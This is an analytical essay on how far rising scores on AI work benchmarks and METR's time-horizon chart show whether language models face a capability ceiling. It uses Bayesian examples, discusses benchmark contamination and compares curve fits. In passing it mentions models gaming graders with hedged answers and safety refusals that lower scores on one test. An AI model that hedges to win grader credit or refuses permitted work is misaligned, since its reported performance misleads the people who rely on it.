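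One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain the leniency. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice, and today's agents are bad at operating professional software. A rising GDPval-AA rating is therefore reasonable evidence that newer models beat older ones, but it provides no evidence about how close any of them is to a professional.

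### What inflates the scores and what depresses them

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in February 2026. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but found several ways the tests differ from actual work.

The most serious limitation is that the instructions are self-contained. In the stage-plot task, the prompt specifies which musicians need which speakers and where the front of the stage goes on the plot. A real technician would have learned the musicians' preferences over weeks of rehearsal, and nobody would have written them all down. Patwardhan and colleagues measured the effect by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find a number. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

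APEX-Agents is more realistic in this respect, because its files include duplicates and half-finished work from unrelated projects. Version 1.1 also hides some of a firm's preferences in old messages, and the agent's instructions mention that these may contain useful information. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. Bennett and colleagues found that these two models did considerably better when they searched. The models could evidently use the information but often failed to look for it, and a test with everything in the prompt would not show this failure.

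All three benchmarks give one prompt and grade one delivery, with no back-and-forth. This inflates scores as a measure of the job, because drawing out what a client wants is a large part of many jobs. But it can also lower them, since an agent that could show a draft or ask a question might avoid a failure. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and a round of comments might have kept some of those from losing.

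Web access gives models hindsight on about 5% of GDPval tasks, which are set at a time that has since passed. One task is to write an analysis forecasting the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened. This inflates scores only a little. Even if hindsight turned every such task from a loss into a win, it would add about five points, and the rise from 47.6% to 74% is more than 26 points. Web pages that have disappeared lower scores, but in February this affected only two of the public tasks.

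Weak scaffolds depress scores. The agents on APEX-Agents had to manage 79 tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary Python libraries, and Brand and Burnham suspected that models would do better writing code directly. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) later reported that agents with a plain command line beat agents without one in a run of all 480 tasks. The original scaffold already included code execution, so this result supports the suspicion only in part. Sun and colleagues' results are clearer. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of Agents' Last Exam in one commercial scaffold and 20.4% in another. On GDPval, changes to the scaffold and a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully together raised its win rate by about five points.

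A better scaffold does not always help much. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, even with an extended time limit and more software installed.

| Feature | Effect on scores | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained instructions | Inflates | GDPval and the Remote Labor Index most, APEX-Agents less |
| No back-and-forth | Inflates as a measure of the job, but can depress individual results | All three that Epoch AI reviewed |
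| Hindsight from the web | Inflates by five points at most | GDPval |
| Credit for hedged answers | Inflates | The original APEX-Agents |
| Weak scaffolds | Depresses | All three that Epoch AI reviewed, and Agents' Last Exam |
| Tasks revised to be hard for particular models | Depresses, for those models above all | APEX-Agents |
| Refusals on safety grounds | Depresses | GDPx |

These flaws affect the rise in scores differently from their level. GDPval's instructions were as complete in September 2025 as in February 2026, so they help explain why scores are high but not why they rose. Scaffolds have improved, and part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from removing a handicap on earlier agents. Hedging is the only flaw that probably grew along with the models, so the later scores on the original APEX-Agents are the most suspect.

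### What a high score establishes about a job

A high GDPval score is good evidence that a model, given clear instructions and the right files, will usually produce something experts like at least as much as a professional's version. GDPval covers a wide range of digital work, but the score is an average over single deliverables, and a job involves more than producing those.

Average scores don't show how reliable a model is. Bennett and colleagues ran each APEX-Agents task four times, and even the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, got only 56.3% of tasks right every time. Averages also give minor flaws, such as a dull layout, the same weight as serious errors. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

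Because of such errors, somebody has to check the work, and checking takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expert then works faster by a factor of

H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

where H is the expert's own time on the task (404 minutes on average), M is the model's time, R is the time for review (109 minutes), and w is the model's win rate. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert, but with a win rate of 39% it made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% and the same times, the factor would be about 1.5. Even a model that won every comparison would bring it only to about 3.6, as long as somebody spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. Going much beyond that requires people to trust the model enough to check less, and a win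 rate alone does not justify that trust.

Deliverables also take up only part of a working week. Before building APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on core activities and most of the rest on meetings, communication, administration and learning. The benchmark's tasks come from those core activities. Each task also stands alone, whereas employees get better at work they repeat, such as monthly accounts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) therefore uses connected assignments, so experience from one can help with the next.

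A benchmark score also doesn't show how much of an occupation a model has left to master. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents, which covers corporate law and two other fields. Mercor listed the same model at 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks that require finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. Lawyers do both kinds of work, but neither score measures the share of a lawyer's job that the model can do. The scores differ because of how long the tasks are, how much they require and how strictly the graders mark them.

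Brand and Burnham concluded that even models with top marks on the three benchmarks they reviewed would be good assistants for separate tasks, not replacements for workers. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. The scores are therefore limited evidence about whether models will plateau. A model could score near the maximum on GDPval and still be stuck below human level at finding out what a client wants, because the people who wrote the prompts had already done that part.

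## How far a benchmark gain should shift the odds

The rise in scores counts against a ceiling only if it would have been less likely with that ceiling than without it. If models were going to level off slightly above today's best systems, scores could still have climbed as they did. A ceiling well below the level of the tests would have made the same climb very unlikely. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a given ceiling are multiplied by the probability of the rise with that ceiling divided by its probability without it.

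### Bayes' rule and a worked example

For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, the odds form of the rule is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last term is the prior odds, or how many times more probable A was than B before the evidence came in. The term before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Suppose A and B are the only possibilities and start out equally likely. If we then observe something four times as likely under A as under B, the odds become 4 to 1, and the probability of A rises to 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence affects the odds only through the likelihood ratio. A result that is equally likely under both hypotheses therefore leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it is.

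The example below applies the rule to three hypotheses about language models. The numbers are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the observed gains | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling below professional desk work | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| A ceiling only where work is hard to check or physical | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
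| No relevant ceiling | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.535, gives the posterior probabilities, which take the evidence into account. Under the first hypothesis, the gains have a probability of only 0.05, because models stuck below professional level should rarely produce work that experts prefer to a professional's. Under the second, the probability is 0.7, because most of the tests supply clear instructions and a definite standard for grading, and none involves physical work. Under the third, it is 0.8 rather than 1, because progress could have been slow even without a ceiling.

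The probability of the low ceiling falls from 30% to 3%. The odds between the other two hypotheses barely change, from 4:3 to 7:6, because the gains were likely under both. LeCun's present position is closest to the second hypothesis and Brown's to the third, so on these numbers the gains do very little to settle their disagreement.

Changing the inputs shows which of these results are robust.

| Change to the example | Low ceiling | Ceiling only for hard-to-check or physical work | No relevant ceiling |
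|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 52% | 45% |
| Priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 9% | 42% | 48% |
| Priors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 | 3% | 82% | 16% |
| Gains have probability 0.3 under a low ceiling | 15% | 46% | 39% |
| Gains have probability 0.3 under the second hypothesis | 4% | 32% | 64% |

Even someone who began with 60% on a low ceiling ends below 10%. The 0.05 matters most for this hypothesis. Someone who puts 0.3 there probably has a different ceiling in mind, above the self-contained tasks in the tests but below a professional's whole job. The gains are much weaker evidence about that kind of ceiling. The odds between the other two hypotheses depend almost entirely on the priors, unless the tests contain a good deal of work that is hard to check. In that case the gains would be surprising under the second hypothesis, as in the last row.

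Few people could defend an exact prior, but the rule also works with ranges. Suppose the prior odds of a low ceiling against no ceiling were between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.8, or 1 to 16, so the new odds lie between 1 to 48 and 3 to 16. People who started far apart would agree that a low ceiling is unlikely if they accept the ratio.

The posteriors also depend on the list being complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hypothesis nobody has considered may fit the evidence better than any on the list. This list omits a cost ceiling, for instance. If that hypothesis had a prior of 0.2 (with the other priors scaled down) and the gains had a probability of 0.7 under it, its posterior would be about 25%, and the posterior for "no relevant ceiling" would fall from 45% to 34%.

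### Why six gains are not six independent results

Likelihood ratios from different benchmarks can be multiplied only if the results are independent of one another under each hypothesis. If six independent gains were each twice as likely without a ceiling as with one, the combined ratio would be 2⁶, or 64. The actual results are not independent, because the same few models lead most of the lists. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, holds the top score on both APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, so those two records are partly the same evidence.

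A simple model shows how much this matters. Treat the n results as measurements of a single ability, with bell-shaped errors and the same correlation ρ between the errors of every pair. If each result alone has a likelihood ratio of L, all of them together have

L^[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

Six results with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 64 if ρ is 0, 8 if ρ is 0.2, about 3.3 if ρ is 0.5, and 2 if ρ is 1.

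Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Putting 0.73 into the formula gives a combined ratio of about 2.4. That is probably too low, because some of the benchmarks covered models released years apart, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything, which raises the correlation. The formula should use the correlation that remains when we assume a given hypothesis is true, and nobody has measured that. Even a modest correlation, though, would bring the combined ratio well below 64.

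Other analyses also show that scores move together, but their estimates of how closely differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a share of 90%, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a wider mix of tests, found that the main dimension accounted for about half of the variation.

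That last analysis offers two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so six gains are repeated measurements of the same improvement. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. The gains are then more independent, but each comes from work on its own field, so together they are weaker evidence about a field where nobody has done that work. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent one in a second, weaker dimension, on which Claude models did well at agentic tasks and relatively badly at vision and mathematics.

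Benchmarks can also share errors in grading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Two benchmarks ranked the models more similarly if both used a language model as judge, and this predicted the similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. The tests were single questions, not long jobs, so the effect may differ for agents. But APEX-Agents and GDPval-AA both rely on a language model as judge, and a weakness common to such judges could raise scores on both.

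The worked example avoids the problem by treating all the gains as one observation with one probability under each hypothesis. Anyone who updates one benchmark at a time has to estimate how likely each gain was under each hypothesis, given the gains already counted. After five gains, a sixth from the same models is fairly likely under any hypothesis, so it should shift the odds only slightly.

### Benchmarks that start where models fail

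A test that every current model passes is of little use to a developer, so people build new ones out of tasks that current models fail. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* (seanzcai, 2026) describes demand in the data market for benchmarks "one step" above what models can do, which most models fail but developers can soon improve on with existing methods. The tasks in APEX-Agents were revised, partly by language models, to make them harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far the revisions had made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work.

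Tests also fall out of use when models get good at them. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them secret.

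The same thing happens to single tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the rubric. The researchers had already removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. That made sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but the 65% therefore leaves out a task that models could already usually do.

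Benchmarks in current use will therefore tend to start low and rise steeply as long as models are improving at all, which is consistent with both views. A ceiling only rules out a rise past it, and how steeply scores rise before that point is weak evidence of where the ceiling is. Selection also has an opposite effect, because a list of the tests that attract the most attention at any moment makes models look weaker than they are.

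Choosing which results to report can weaken the evidence further. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a benchmark has a 20% chance of a steep rise in a year if there is a low ceiling and an 80% chance if there is none. A steep rise on a benchmark chosen beforehand then has a likelihood ratio of 4. But if someone watches ten independent benchmarks and reports the steepest rise, the chance that at least one rises steeply is 89% with the ceiling and almost 100% without it, so the ratio falls to about 1.1.

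Scores can even rise without any improvement in the models. Imagine 1,000 candidate tasks, of which a model always passes 400, never passes another 400, and passes the remaining 200 half the time. The test's makers run the model once and keep only the roughly 500 tasks it fails, so its starting score is zero. On a second run, the same model will pass about 50 of them, or 10%, because about 100 of the kept tasks are ones it passes half the time. Using a fresh run on the kept tasks as the starting score would remove this effect.

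### Training aimed at the test

A benchmark score is evidence of an ability only if a model needs that ability to get the score. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a tiny model that could not process language scored at or near the best published result on LIBERO, which tests how well robots handle objects and was used in 79 papers in March 2026 alone. A high LIBERO score is therefore very little evidence that a model can follow instructions.

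*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways training can inflate a language model's score. In "benchmaxxing", a developer trains on similar tasks or tunes the model to what the grader rewards. In "benchleaking", the test's own questions or answers get into the training data. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of an older programming test, including reference solutions that were not in its input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average on 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. Two of the others lost about 1.5 points or less. The correction is harsh, since a model might well be able to solve a question it has also memorised, but the contrast shows that leaks can affect one model far more than another.

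None of those 20 benchmarks tests long professional tasks. The nearest evidence is from DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 software tasks written from scratch to limit such leaks. A variant called MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of them. When the benchleaking researchers ran the models themselves, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so inflation may not account for all of the 13.3-point and 15.8-point drops. Both models kept about four-fifths of their scores, which they could not have done by memory alone.

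Developers can buy practice material for professional-work tests too. Surge AI's sales page *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers a data set called "GDPval-Verified", with long tasks from 30 professional fields and an expert's answer to each. Some customers can train on a data set first and pay only if it improves the metrics they care about. The page names no buyers, but it shows that suppliers expect laboratories to pay for higher scores on tests like GDPval.

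The effect on the worked example is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that leaks or tricks that fool the grader were strong enough to raise the scores wherever the ceiling lay, and suppose that in that case the gains had a probability of 0.8 under every hypothesis. Under a low ceiling, their overall probability is then

(1 − q) × 0.05 + q × 0.8

If q is 0.2, this comes to 0.20, and the likelihood ratio between no ceiling and a low one falls from 16 to 4. The final probability of a low ceiling is then 10% instead of 3%. If q is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.9 and the probability is 19%. The original result therefore depends on the scores being mostly sound.

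Practice on similar tasks undermines that result much less than leaks do. If a language model has practised on a thousand financial models and then builds a good one for a company it has never seen, it can build financial models, and any ceiling on its ability must be above that kind of work. Practice does weaken the inference from financial models to work for which nobody sells a training set. The gain on Mercor's new GDPval-style tasks is evidence against leaks, if those tasks stayed private, but it can't show whether models have also improved at other kinds of work.

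### Claims revised after the results

A likelihood applies to a particular version of a hypothesis, and people revise their hypotheses, as LeCun did when he changed his mind about mathematics. His newer claim fits the results, but he already knew them when he made it.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that a prediction came before the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes them down, and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out right. Only the second list gives us much reason to bet on heads, because someone guessing is very unlikely to get 99 tosses right, so the second person probably has some way of knowing. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing itself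 added nothing. In his view, a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has independent reasons behind it, and those reasons make it stronger.

On both Karl Popper's and Imre Lakatos's accounts, a revised claim needs support from something other than the results that prompted the revision. Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if its author introduced it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody could test it independently. Lakatos was more tolerant. He thought every research programme has a hard core, which its supporters keep, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which they adjust when results go against the programme. He accepted these adjustments as long as each new version predicted something new and at least some of those predictions came true.

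An adjustment can even be well supported by the data that prompted it. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to test Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend their light by 1.75 arcseconds. One set of images from Brazil disagreed, and the astronomers discarded it on the ground that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Deborah Mayo argues that they were right, because their claim about the mirror had passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. (The philosopher Robert Hudson disputes this and thinks there was good reason to doubt the claim.)

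LeCun's revision does reasonably well by Popper's standard, because anyone can test it. His theory of predictable sequences implies that models should write legal memos about as well as code. The theory also fits the core claim of his programme, which has always been that symbols are easier to predict than the physical world. But it has not yet met Lakatos's second condition, that a new prediction come true.

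Under Bayes' rule, having to narrow a claim to fit new results counts against it. Suppose that in 2024 someone was sure of a ceiling and thought it equally likely to show up first in mathematics, in programming, in other desk work, or only in physical work. Success in mathematics and programming rules out the first two versions. The other two gave those results a probability of one, but the claim as a whole gave them only one half, so it becomes less likely relative to any rival that gave them more. The results don't count against someone who said from the start that only physical work would stop the models. John Worrall makes a related point without reference to dates. He thinks a result's support for a theory depends on whether it follows naturally from the theory's core or needs an assumption tailored to fit it.

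A fair rule is therefore to judge each claim by the version that existed before the results, and to give a revised version further credit only for results that weren't used to revise it. By this rule, LeCun keeps the credit for saying in 2022 that robots would lag and for accepting in 2024 that models could pass professional exams. He gets only a little credit for this, because Moravec's paradox had already made the pattern familiar to everyone in the field, including people who expect no plateau. He also deserves credit for making a far riskier prediction about the object on the pushed table, but he was wrong about what text contains.

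Supporters of the continuation view can also change their claim by expanding the list of "ordinary improvements". Someone who expected larger models and more data to be enough, and who now counts reinforcement learning, written reasoning and scaffolds as ordinary, has widened the claim after seeing what worked. If that person had put half of their confidence in size and data alone, they can't restore that half by pointing to the later successes of other methods. To make the view testable again, its supporters would have to say now which future additions would count as ordinary and which as a different approach.

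They also need independent evidence when they explain away a low score. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Anyone can check for faulty tests without knowing whether models have a ceiling. A weak scaffold is a good explanation only if a better one raises the score. Claude Opus 4.5 still did badly on the Remote Labor Index after the first improvements to the scaffold, so at that point a weak scaffold was not a good explanation for its low score.

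## Why a rising curve does not show where it will level off

A single score can only rule out ceilings below it. A series of scores might reveal more, because growth towards a limit must eventually slow, and the slowing might show well before the limit. The most often cited series is METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR fits an exponential curve, which has no upper limit, to the points. In early 2026 three researchers fitted a different curve to many of the same points and got a limit of a few hours.

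### Three curves that start out alike

An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every equal period. An S-curve starts in almost the same way, then slows and flattens out below a maximum. The most common S-curve is the logistic:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here h(t) is the time horizon at time t, K is the maximum and r is the early growth rate. The midpoint, m, is when the curve reaches half of K and stops getting steeper.

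Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months. The table compares exponential growth with two S-curves, one levelling off at 1,000 hours and the other at 100.

| Months | Exponential | S-curve with a maximum of 1,000 hours | S-curve with a maximum of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
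| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

After eight months the lowest curve is 4% below the exponential, and after 16 months it is 14% below. The gap becomes obvious only around that curve's midpoint, in month 27.

Estimating the maximum from early data is harder still, because small changes in the measurements can greatly change the result. Three evenly spaced measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve. If they are 1, 4 and 14 hours, the curve levels off at 64 hours. If the last one is 15 hours, the maximum is 136 hours. If it is 16, the points lie on an exponential and there is no maximum. Real measurements are far less precise than these one-hour differences. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from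 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the chart, gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting an S-curve. It also says a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is slightly overstated, since a logistic curve with a maximum far above the data fits early growth about as well as an exponential does. The data therefore cannot show where a ceiling is or rule out a high one.

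### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

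In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b controls how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is two hours, the agent succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon, roughly the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work on its own, and the agent's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so they are closer to a new employee's or freelancer's than to an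 experienced colleague's.

The measurements are weakest for long tasks. When METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR (2026) reported that people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and that the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

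The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and recent growth look slower than it was.

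### The record since March 2025

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates have mostly been shorter.

| Published | What it covers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2024 | About 185 days |
| August 2025 | 2025 so far | About 135 days |
| January 2026 | 2019 onwards, partly on new tasks | 196 days |
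| February 2026 | 2019 onwards | 183 days |
| February 2026 | 2023 onwards | 123 days (interval 100 to 149) |
| November 2026 | Frontier models, with much longer tasks added | About 3.6 months, or 110 days |

The August estimates come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the 196 days from METR's January post. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* listed the February revisions, which cut the figure for 2023 onwards from 165 days to 123. For November, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cited a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the starting date, because a trend line that begins in 2019 includes the slower early years. The November figure lies inside February's interval, so the pace may not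 have changed during 2026.

In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If it had kept the same tasks, the chart would soon have flattened however much the models improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results of METR's updated evaluations on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also reported that the exponential trend continued, although models did less well on work that required judgement.

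On a logistic curve, the doubling time can only lengthen. If it starts at four months, it is 4.4 months when the curve reaches a tenth of its maximum and eight months at the midpoint. The measured doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four, so the horizons are not following a single logistic curve that is well past its midpoint. But the measurements don't rule out a maximum ten times the present level, which would have lengthened a doubling time of 110 days to only about 122 so far. That change would be hard to detect, since February's interval was 49 days wide.

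### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani make the best-argued case from this data for an approaching plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. METR had written that any midpoint lay far in the future, but the midpoint of the fitted curve was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

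Ge and colleagues' curve passed closer to the points than METR's did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They acknowledged that they had measured the error on the same points they used for the fit, and said that their main aim was to locate the midpoint. The two fits also treated errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. A 50% error on a four-minute horizon is then two minutes, while a 10% error on GPT-5's is 14 minutes, and squaring makes the second count almost 50 times as much. The shape of their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, even though the record goes back to 2019.

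A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. A straight line between them gives about 1.8 hours at the midpoint, 6 June, and so an implied ceiling of about 3.6 hours. Even doubling GPT-5's horizon gives only about 4.6 hours, and that is too high because GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint.

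METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper. Its horizon was about 12 hours, more than three times the implied maximum, and the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the more generous estimate of that maximum. The comparison is a little rough because METR measured Opus 4.6 on the expanded suite rather than the 170 tasks behind the S-curve. But if an error in the human times shifted every horizon by the same factor, it would also shift the implied maximum, and Opus 4.6 would still exceed it by the same ratio.

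The simple S-curve was therefore wrong about hours on METR's tasks. Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were and that continued exponential growth was plausible, so they had not offered the curve as a firm forecast. A few more months of data overturned their own fit, which supports their point about fragility.

### The two-part model

Their other model separates what a language model can do without reasoning from what trained reasoning adds:

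h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each of the two components follows its own S-curve, and the gammas are constants that set their importance. The formula multiplies the components because reasoning helps strong models a lot but is of little use to weak ones. In the fit, the base component passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The reasoning component was projected to reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from pretraining were already slowing, reasoning was sustaining overall progress, and the total would level off some time after mid-2026 unless a new source of progress appeared.

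Ge and colleagues also tried the same formula with exponential components and with flexible curves called splines. The S-curve version had the smallest error, 204, compared with 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials. The simple S-curve had a much smaller error of 27, although 27 and 204 are not strictly comparable because the researchers fitted the two models differently.

Opus 4.6 is consistent with the two-part model, which allowed for rapid growth until the middle of 2026 but limits growth after that. The model put reasoning at half of its maximum on 6 June 2026, so further gains from reasoning could at most double the horizon. The base component was already past its own midpoint, so its remaining gains would less than double the horizon. Together, the two could increase the horizon less than fourfold, and probably closer to twofold, because the base component had by then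 been flattening for 18 months.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.9-fold between 6 June and 20 November, and fourfold by about 10 January 2027. If the pace has held since June, the model is already doubtful and will fail outright early in 2027. The November figure does not show that the pace has held, because a trend fitted to language models from a longer period can hide a recent slowdown.

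*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed progress at Anthropic in November 2026. METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Most of the faster period came before the predicted slowdown, though, so the finding counts only a little against the two-part model.

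### How several S-curves can look like an exponential

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens when many S-curves multiply together. They considered a product of k logistic curves, all equally steep, with midpoints spaced evenly at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic curve with a maximum of 1. Long before its midpoint, each factor grows exponentially at a rate of 1, and long after it, the factor stays close to 1 and contributes nothing. The growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so the whole product starts out growing at a rate of k. With three components the rate is about 3 at first, falls to about 2 after the first midpoint and to 1 after the second, and approaches zero after the third. Ge and colleagues proved that between the first midpoint and the last the product stays close to

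exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

and that after the last midpoint it lies between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum itself.

So growth continues until the last midpoint, but it keeps slowing down. It stays steady only if new components start as old ones flatten. Suppose a new technique arrives every year, and each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by eight and then adds nothing more. Eight is three doublings, so the horizon doubles every four months on average. The chart would look like a single exponential with no limit, even though the gain from each technique is limited.

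This is probably the most useful idea in the paper, and people on both sides can accept it. It fits the history reasonably well, since reasoning models arrived just as many people thought larger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains. It also explains why a long exponential record is weaker evidence than it looks. New techniques have so far arrived often enough to sustain the growth, and even a little faster than the gains from old ones faded, since the doubling time got shorter. Whether the next one will arrive depends on research, and extending the curve assumes that it will.

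The theorem does not show that the current programme as a whole has a ceiling either. If pretraining passed its midpoint in 2024, that suggests at most a ceiling on next-token training alone, and developers may add other components after reasoning.

### A forecast that was too low

Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, also predicted too little progress. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

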